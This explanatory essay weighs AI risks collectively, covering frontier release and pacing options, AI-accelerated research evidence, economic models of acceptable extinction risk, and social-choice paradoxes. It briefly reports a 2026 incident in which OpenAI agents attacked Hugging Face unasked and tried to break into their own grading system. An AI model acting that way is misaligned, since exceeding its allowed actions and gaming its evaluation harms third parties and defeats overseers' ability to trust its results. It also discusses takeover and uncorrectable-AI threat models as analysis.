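# Weighing AI Risks Together: Collective Cost-Benefit Decisions, the Costs of Delay and Failures of Coordination

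## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When one of these companies finishes a model more capable than its last, it can start selling the model, hold it back while testers look for dangers, or go further and stop building the next one. The consequences fall mostly on people who have no say in the choice. A model that helps a laboratory find a new drug may also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. A hasty release would mostly hurt different people from the patients an early release would save.

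Nobody has settled whose decision this is. Companies have usually made it themselves. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more regular form of government control. Outside testers would examine each frontier model, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

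### From training to release

A frontier model is first pretrained to predict text using a very large dataset. Engineers track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how well the model compresses the information in text. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

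The company then starts using the model internally. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model available "exclusively within the AI provider that developed it". Public deployment, the release of a model to the general public, comes weeks or months later, if it comes at all. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use.

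Outsiders have little idea how wide that gap is, and it may widen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but companies would have a commercial reason to keep the models internal, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company whose rivals lack it.

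Many company safety policies rely on tests just before public deployment. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR compared this approach with crash tests for cars, where the main danger is to the customer. The comparison does not fit a model that the maker's own staff have used for months before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release because what a company does with its best model in private determines which models the public gets later, and when.

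### AI that speeds up AI research

The main private use in question is building the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides that work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). AI has progressed further in engineering. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

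The models are also strong at well-specified experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, but these moments were chosen because the human had erred, and the judge was another copy of Claude. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

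In recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

Short of that, faster coding does not speed up progress proportionally. Suppose coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project now takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that AI assistance does not by itself supply more chips or data, so if the overall pace of progress has doubled, the pace of the research work must have more than doubled.

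METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether overall progress has doubled. Its investigators spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff. They found that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

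The number is less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

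Sceptics had already objected to Anthropic's June report. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl dismissed the talk of recursive self-improvement as a "hype train", and Noah Giansiracusa said the growing share of AI-written code showed only that the technology was helpful. METR's later assessment answers part of that objection, because it measures how capable the models became rather than how much code they produced. It does not settle whether the acceleration will lead to further acceleration. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly a doubling of pace that is plausibly due to AI.

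The question is more pressing in December 2026 than it was two years earlier. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; by early 2026 its best model could complete tasks that take twelve hours, at a success rate of one in two. METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Control of AI systems has not kept up with their capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because of this acceleration and because of an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to break into the system that graded them. By then more than 1,200 employees of leading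 AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if needed.

### Delaying, restricting, pausing and pacing

"Slowing down AI" can refer to four different acts, and much confusion comes from treating an argument for one as an argument for another.

A company delays release when it has a finished model but makes the public wait for it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before releasing GPT-4. During such a delay, the company can still use the model itself and work on its successor.

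Restricting release means that a company shares a model only with chosen partners. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme, and in the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The partners could begin repairs before attackers had the same tool, but the public got little direct experience of what the model could do.

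A pause is a halt to the development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to enforce it. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving none for training. People would keep using existing AI. The usual worry about a pause is overhang, meaning unused computing power or knowledge that builds up during the pause and could make progress jump when it ends.

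Pacing means deliberately setting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Kaplan summarises an example that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026. Each company would adopt the same series of limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and would promise to stay below each one until its methods for understanding and monitoring its models had passed a set milestone.

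The line between pausing and pacing is not sharp. A company that reaches one of Pachocki's limits before the milestone has to wait, which for that company is much like a pause. Writers also use the terms differently. Lifland and colleagues list a temporary pause among their options for pacing, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing infeasible and undesirable but supports pacing. The more important distinction is between delay and restriction, which govern who may use an existing model, and pausing and pacing, which govern when the next one is created.

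### Expected value and existential risk

Comparing these options requires a way to handle uncertain outcomes. The standard tool is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a release will bring a benefit worth 100 units if it goes well and a loss of 500 if it goes badly. With a 10% chance of the bad outcome, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, and release looks right. At 20%, it is 80 − 100 = −20, and release looks wrong. The break-even probability is one in six. Two people who agree on every benefit and harm can therefore disagree about release only because they estimate this probability differently, and neither of them can measure it.

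The calculation becomes even more sensitive to small probabilities when the possible loss is very large. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, for instance because an AI system, or a small group that commands one, gains permanent control over people. If the loss in the example were 100,000 instead of 500, the break-even probability would drop to about one in a thousand. Small probabilities also accumulate. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a rule requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% per month. Over a year, a risk at that limit would add up to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

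Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train and test their models. If he is right, an expected-value calculation that treats the probability of disaster as fixed leaves out the effect that a slower pace is supposed to have on it.

### Three problems at once

Societies deciding about AI risks together face three difficulties. First, they have to weigh benefits against harms for everyone at once, although these fall on different people and cannot be measured in a common unit. Second, they have to give institutions time to adapt. A legislature can take several years to pass a law, while by Amodei's account, AI went in only four years from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the software written at the leading developers. Third, they have to act together. Axios's *AI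 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leading AI developers as converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary, while no company can risk slowing down alone.

A solution to one of these can fail because of another. Suppose a company finishes model A on 1 January and, with A's help, will finish a stronger model B on 1 September. If it releases A at once, hospitals, banks and lawmakers have eight months to get used to A before B exists. If it holds A back for six months of testing but keeps using it in the laboratory, they have only two months. The delay denies criminals access to A for half a year, which may be a large benefit, but B is still finished on the same date. This is the main argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* against holding back a model unless the company also slows development and internal deployment.

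The dates slightly favour early release, since competitors could use A to speed up their own research and a system equal to B might then appear before September. But suppose that doesn't happen, and the company stops all work on B during the six months of testing. B then arrives on 1 March of the following year, and the public again has eight months between A and B, provided that no rival reaches B's level in the meantime. If a rival does so in September, the company has lost its lead and hospitals, banks and lawmakers still have only two months.

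## Putting AI's benefits and dangers on one scale

To decide whether eight months of preparation are worth more than six months in which criminals go without model A, someone has to measure the value of both on one scale. Governments usually do this with cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists the effects of each option, assigns each effect a probability and a money value, discounts future effects, and adds up the results.

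Suppose a regulator is considering two extra months of security tests before a release. The tests would cut the chance of an attack that does $20 billion of damage from 3% to 1%, a benefit of 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million. During those two months, hospitals would go without a tool that would have saved 30 lives, a loss of $300 million at $10 million a life, and other customers would lose services worth $50 million. The benefit of the tests exceeds these losses by $50 million. But if the attack would come ten years later, discounting at 3% a year reduces the benefit to about $298 million, which is $52 million less than the losses.

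The $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Economists derive it from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies routinely use values of about this size. At that value, escaping a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). Even a small chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone therefore weighs heavily in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

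### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Adding up money this way treats a dollar gained by one person as making up for a dollar lost by another. The usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If an AI translation service is worth $50 million to its customers and costs translators $20 million in earnings, it passes, even if the translators never receive anything.

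Critics have long objected that the test leaves compensation unpaid and favors rich people, who can offer more money for the same benefit. A risk of extinction adds another problem, because if AI kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. Any payment for bearing the risk would have to come beforehand. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, defines such a payment as the extra consumption that leaves a person exactly as well off with a given probability of death as without it. The payment is modest for tiny risks, which is why some people take dangerous jobs, but perhaps no amount would be enough for a large risk. A worker can also turn down a dangerous job, whereas a risk of extinction falls equally on people who would refuse the payment.

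### The acceptable-risk formula

To find out how large a risk is worth taking, economists use a utility function, which turns a person's consumption of goods and services into a number for well-being. Let U₀ be utility in a world without advanced AI, and U₁ utility in a world where advanced AI has arrived and gone well. Extinction has a utility of zero. If p is the probability that AI kills everyone, the expected utility of developing it is

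(1 − p) × U₁ + p × 0.

Developing AI is better than going without it when (1 − p) × U₁ is greater than U₀, which is to say when

p < 1 − U₀/U₁.

Suppose utility today is 5 and AI, if all goes well, makes everyone ten times as rich. Consumption, c, is 1 today and would rise to 10. Under logarithmic utility, a common choice, utility is 5 + ln c and would rise to 5 + 2.30 = 7.30, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 5/7.30, or about 31.5%. Under another common choice, 6 − 1/c, utility would rise to 5.9, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 5/5.9, or about 15.3%. The gap between these acceptable risks widens as the potential gain in consumption grows.

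| Consumption if AI goes well | Acceptable risk, utility 5 + ln c | Acceptable risk, utility 6 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| 10 times | 31.5% | 15.3% |
| 100 times | 47.9% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 times | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 16.7% |

Both functions put today's utility at 5, give the same value to a small gain in consumption, and make a year of life worth five years of consumption. They differ in curvature, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69. With 6 − 1/c, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so utility never reaches 6. Since a person already has 5 of the 6 units, no amount of wealth can justify a risk above one in six under this function.

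A coin toss illustrates the difference. Heads multiplies your consumption for life and tails halves it. Someone with logarithmic utility takes the bet if heads more than doubles consumption. Someone with utility 6 − 1/c refuses it however large the prize, because halving consumption lowers utility by one unit and even infinite riches would raise it by only one. Many people would probably refuse too, but a coin toss over half your income is very different from a gamble over a tenfold rise in world consumption, which nobody has experienced.

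Under the curved function, Weitzman's compensation is also possible only up to a certain level of risk. To accept a 1% risk of death, a person with utility 6 − 1/c needs about 5% more consumption for life. A 10% risk requires 2.25 times today's consumption, a 15% risk 8.5 times, and a 16% risk 21 times. Above one in six, no amount of consumption is enough, so the Kaldor-Hicks test yields no result.

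### Growth and longer lives

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; journal article 2024) built the same trade-off into models of a growing economy. Jones argues that the AI systems most likely to transform living standards are also the ones most likely to pose an existential risk. An analyst therefore can't assess the benefits and dangers separately.

In his simpler model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed risk of extinction for each year of use. Society should stop running the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption, since it is valued at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more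 to lose from extinction and gain less from further growth.

With a yearly risk of 1%, society should go on until the value reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, in which consumption grows 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. The curvature of a utility function is usually measured by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for functions such as 6 − 1/c. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping value is 5, which the United States has already passed, so it should never start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows the true one, although the decision depends heavily on it.

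His richer model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
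|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. The acceptable-risk formula on its own would give 14.3%, because current utility is 6 out of a possible 7. The cut-off is half that because the economy would keep growing without AI, so a good part of the gain would arrive anyway.

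Longer lives matter far more than greater wealth here. Halving mortality raises the cut-off at a risk aversion of 2 from 4.9% to 29.0%, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does. A longer life and a risk of extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". This result supports the case for haste more than any other in the paper, but it depends on a comparison that favours AI. It assumes that AI doubles the human lifespan and that medicine without AI never reduces mortality. If medicine would achieve part of the gain without AI, the acceptable risk is lower.

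The model also compares AI with no AI, whereas most proposals for pacing compare AI now with AI later. Jones points out that investment in safety may reduce the risk, in which case it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before taking the gamble. Nick Bostrom has modelled the best moment for developing superintelligence along these lines.

### A much stricter cut-off

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, strongly favor caution. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. They imagine a benevolent planner who must choose between a world where people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and one where AI takes over the main decisions and the economy grows much faster, by 30% a year in their baseline. The baseline also assumes a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5.

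The planner then accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%, and accepts certain extinction later only if it is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never develops the technology. A risk aversion of 2 lowers the cut-off for immediate extinction to about one in 87,000, while logarithmic utility raises it to 45%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

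That conclusion depends on how consumption is scaled as well as on risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their published cut-offs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses a value of 6, based on US policy. People in the model are so close to the maximum possible utility that even explosive growth would add almost nothing. Using Jones's value of 6 and keeping the rest of the baseline unchanged raises the cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%. The verdict against transformative AI "in nearly all scenarios" therefore looks fragile.

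The argument for spending more on safety holds up better. Logarithmic utility implies that a year of life is worth only about 11 years of consumption. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, assuming the economy grows by 30% a year if humanity survives.

### A probability without frequencies

An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys. For the destruction of humanity by AI, Growiec and Prettner find neither precedents nor close analogies. They split the probability into four parts: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that, having started with good goals, it later goes wrong and cannot be corrected (p₄). The total is

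p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone with no idea about any of these might put each at one half, which gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The split makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it adds no data, and the values Growiec and Prettner try are their own guesses.

Expert opinion doesn't settle how large the risk is. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those medians are at or above Jones's cut-offs when AI only raises growth and risk aversion is 2, but well below his cut-offs when AI also lengthens lives. Someone who accepts the survey's medians would therefore get opposite recommendations from Jones's model depending on whether they expect AI to lengthen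 lives.

Officials face the same problem elsewhere. In the United States, a White House office reviews every significant regulation based on its cost-benefit analysis. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the techniques work when analysts can quantify the probability of harm with reasonable confidence, but that there is no agreed method for when they can't. This condition is called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

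### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Using a rough guess for the worst cases can make a cost-benefit analysis badly wrong. The best-known argument for this is Weitzman's dismal theorem, which concerns fat-tailed risks, where outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Losses in wars and financial crashes have much fatter tails than adult height, for which nobody is three times the average.

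Weitzman's argument begins with a bell curve of possible changes in consumption. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, so analysts estimate its width from a limited number of observations, few of which are disasters. Once they allow for error in that estimate, the bell curve becomes a distribution with fat tails. Weitzman then asks how much one extra unit of consumption would be worth in each possible future. It would be worth far more to a starving society than to a comfortable one. As the disasters get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. This result holds for any finite amount of data.

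Weitzman was writing about climate change. He put the chance of an eventual warming of more than 10°C at about 5% and of more than 20°C at about 1%, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". He also knew that setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall removes the infinity. His floor depends on the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. But the answer then depends heavily on the floor, and nobody knows the right value for a whole civilisation.

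The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It holds only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. When he examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that the theorem would require a risk aversion of about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe. The theorem's utility function also has the absurd consequence that a society using it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

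His other objection matters more for AI. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but leaves out policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, their badness is no reason to prefer one policy to another. A regulator therefore needs to know how much each option changes the chance of the worst outcome. If a rival would build the same dangerous system a few months later, one company's restraint may change that chance very little.

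Nordhaus found no "loaded gun" in the climate data, though he listed "robotic enslavement" among the other extreme events that deserve attention. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities, and that seems the right way to read him when applying his work to AI. The models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner avoid the infinity because they set the utility of extinction at zero, which makes the loss finite. But his practical complaint still applies to them. One assumption about what life is worth relative to consumption moved the cut-off from 0.28% to 16%, and it plays much the same role as the floor in his own model. Nordhaus could use ice cores and economic history to put limits on the climate risk, but AI has no comparable record.

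### Discounting and future people

At a discount rate of 3%, a harm 50 years away counts for less than a quarter of the same harm today. One reason to discount is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. Another is impatience, which is much harder to defend when the people who wait are not the people who suffer.

A lower discount rate does not always favour caution. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 88% under logarithmic utility, because a patient planner gives great weight to centuries of fast growth. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the same cut lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because utility then has a ceiling that a patient planner can reach through slow growth without gambling. If extinction comes later instead of at once, a lower discount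 rate always makes AI less acceptable. At the same risk aversion of 1.5, the earliest acceptable date for extinction moves from 118 years after the takeover to more than 3,500.

Jones finds a similar reversal. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change mortality. If AI halves mortality, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. This is because mortality works like a discount rate in his model. When both are close to zero, halving mortality makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable as the future without it, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching that future is enough to justify the risk.

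Few people would take those odds, and the result depends on a view about future people. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives and holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population. In a simpler example of his, the same number of people is born each year and lifespans double, so the number alive at any time doubles too. Someone who maximises total welfare without discounting should then accept a risk of extinction of up to 50% in exchange for the longer lives. A person who cares about average welfare, or who thinks that ending humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, has no reason to agree. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people feel these are different.

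Leaving future people out also has odd effects. If only people alive today count, an AI that might greatly extend their lives can justify a large gamble, because they will all die within about a century anyway. If future people count fully and nobody discounts their welfare, extinction destroys so much that no gain in consumption could justify any risk of it. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this second view "overshoots". It would also oblige the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, and a democratic government could not adopt it as policy.

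They argue that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much spending is justified, giving future generations no weight and assuming a risk of between 0% and 2% that society can partly reduce. In most cases, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, and the average worthwhile amount over many simulations is above 8%. The exceptions are mainly cases in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. So the dispute over future people matters a lot for whether to stop AI and much less for whether to pay for making it safer.

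### Precaution and the worst case

Some people would rather apply the precautionary principle than weigh benefits against dangers. In its strong form, the principle requires regulators to block an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a principle that forbids every step that might cause serious harm forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all". Releasing an AI model and holding it back can both lead to deaths, so the principle seems to give an answer only if one considers a single danger and ignores the rest.

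Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis mainly because it makes officials list the effects of every option. This gives some protection against the tendency for frightening events that come easily to mind to drive policy while less noticeable losses go uncounted. His defence often holds even when probabilities are uncertain. For example, an official who can't say whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10% can still check whether the two figures would lead to different decisions.

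Officials who have no idea of the probabilities can use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example of a release that brings either a gain of 100 units or a loss of 500, officials using maximin would hold the model back whether the chance of the loss is one in two or one in a million. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice in those cases. His book *Averting Catastrophe* argues that maximin may even be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

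AI seems to fit that description, but it also fits the exceptions. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein warns against eliminating the worst case when doing so imposes high costs, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. A doubling of the human lifespan would be such a miracle, and the option that could bring it is also the one that could lead to extinction. Maximin is therefore most persuasive for measures that guard against the worst case and give up little, such as two more months of testing. It is a much weaker argument for renouncing advanced AI for good. A temporary halt falls in between, partly because of the option value of waiting, which keeps both choices open while evidence comes in.

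The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who cannot assign probabilities. They give the worst outcome a weight w, based on how pessimistic they are, and the best outcome a weight of 1 − w. Maximin is the case where w is 1. If extinction is valued at zero and a good future at U₁, the gamble on AI is worth (1 − w) × U₁. This is better than a world without AI, valued at U₀, when w is less than 1 − U₀/U₁. The result is the acceptable-risk formula with pessimism in place of probability. An official who refuses to guess the chance of catastrophe still has to choose w, and there are no data for either number.

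## From many judgements to one decision

A commission, a legislature or an electorate usually decides such matters, and its members disagree. An official who chose these numbers alone could at least act on them consistently, but a group may have no single judgement to act on, even if every member reasons well.

### Three regulators and two premises

Suppose three regulators, A, B and C, must decide whether to slow AI development. They agree that slowing is right only if the risk is serious and slowing would reduce it. A accepts both claims. B thinks the risk is serious but doubts that slowing would reduce it, because B expects foreign rivals to build the same systems anyway. C thinks slowing would reduce the risk but that the risk is too small to matter.

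| | The risk is serious | Slowing would reduce it | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each regulator is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for slowing and a majority also rejects slowing, which is known as the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. Most judges on a panel may find that a contract existed, and most may find that the defendant breached it, yet most may also find the defendant not liable.

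Development slows if the regulators vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote only on the conclusion. Voting on premises can even produce a policy that nobody wants. Suppose there is a third premise, that slowing is affordable, and each regulator rejects a different premise. Every premise then has a two-to-one majority, although all three regulators oppose slowing. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same pattern, in which employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution.

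Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the panel will slow development if the chance that both original premises are true is above 40%. A gives each premise 90%, B gives them 90% and 20%, and C gives them 20% and 90%. If the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is 81% for A and 18% for B and C. The average is 39%, so development continues. But if the panel first averages the probabilities for each premise, each gets 67%, the chance that both are true is 44%, and development slows.

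List and Pettit proved a general result about yes-or-no judgements on linked propositions. No method of combining them can guarantee a collective set that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it, if the method also meets three conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- It gives every person the same weight.
- It treats every proposition in the same way.

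The theorem does not show how often groups contradict themselves. If C rejected both premises, the regulators would line up from most to least worried, and the majority would share B's consistent view that the risk is serious but slowing would not help. A divided group can still reach a decision if it gives up one of the theorem's conditions, for example by letting a chair break deadlocks or by always deciding the premises first.

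These solutions have drawbacks. A chair with that power has more influence than the other members, and people often disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone who is certain that slowing would be a disaster may treat that as a reason to doubt that the risk is serious. The panel could also accept only propositions that more than two thirds of members support, which rules out contradictions when there are three linked propositions. In the original example, however, none has that much support, so the panel would decide nothing and development would continue.

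### Full speed, pacing or a ban

A different problem arises when people rank three or more options. Suppose three voters rank full speed, pacing and a ban as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Full speed | Pacing | Ban |
| Voter 2 | Pacing | Ban | Full speed |
| Voter 3 | Ban | Full speed | Pacing |

Voter 3 thinks pacing would give rivals the lead without removing the danger. Two of the three voters prefer full speed to pacing, two prefer pacing to a ban, and two prefer a ban to full speed. So whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer one of the others.

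Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the result. If the first vote is between full speed and pacing, full speed wins and then loses to a ban. If the first vote is between pacing and a ban, pacing wins and then loses to full speed. If the first vote is between full speed and a ban, the ban wins and then loses to pacing.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet together when there are more than two options:

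- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Critics reply that nobody should expect a method to meet all five conditions. For decisions about AI, the critics have the better case, because there are two ways to avoid the theorem's result.

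One approach is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow's method leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Cost-benefit analysis counts strength of preference and so avoids cycles, though it is still biased towards the rich.

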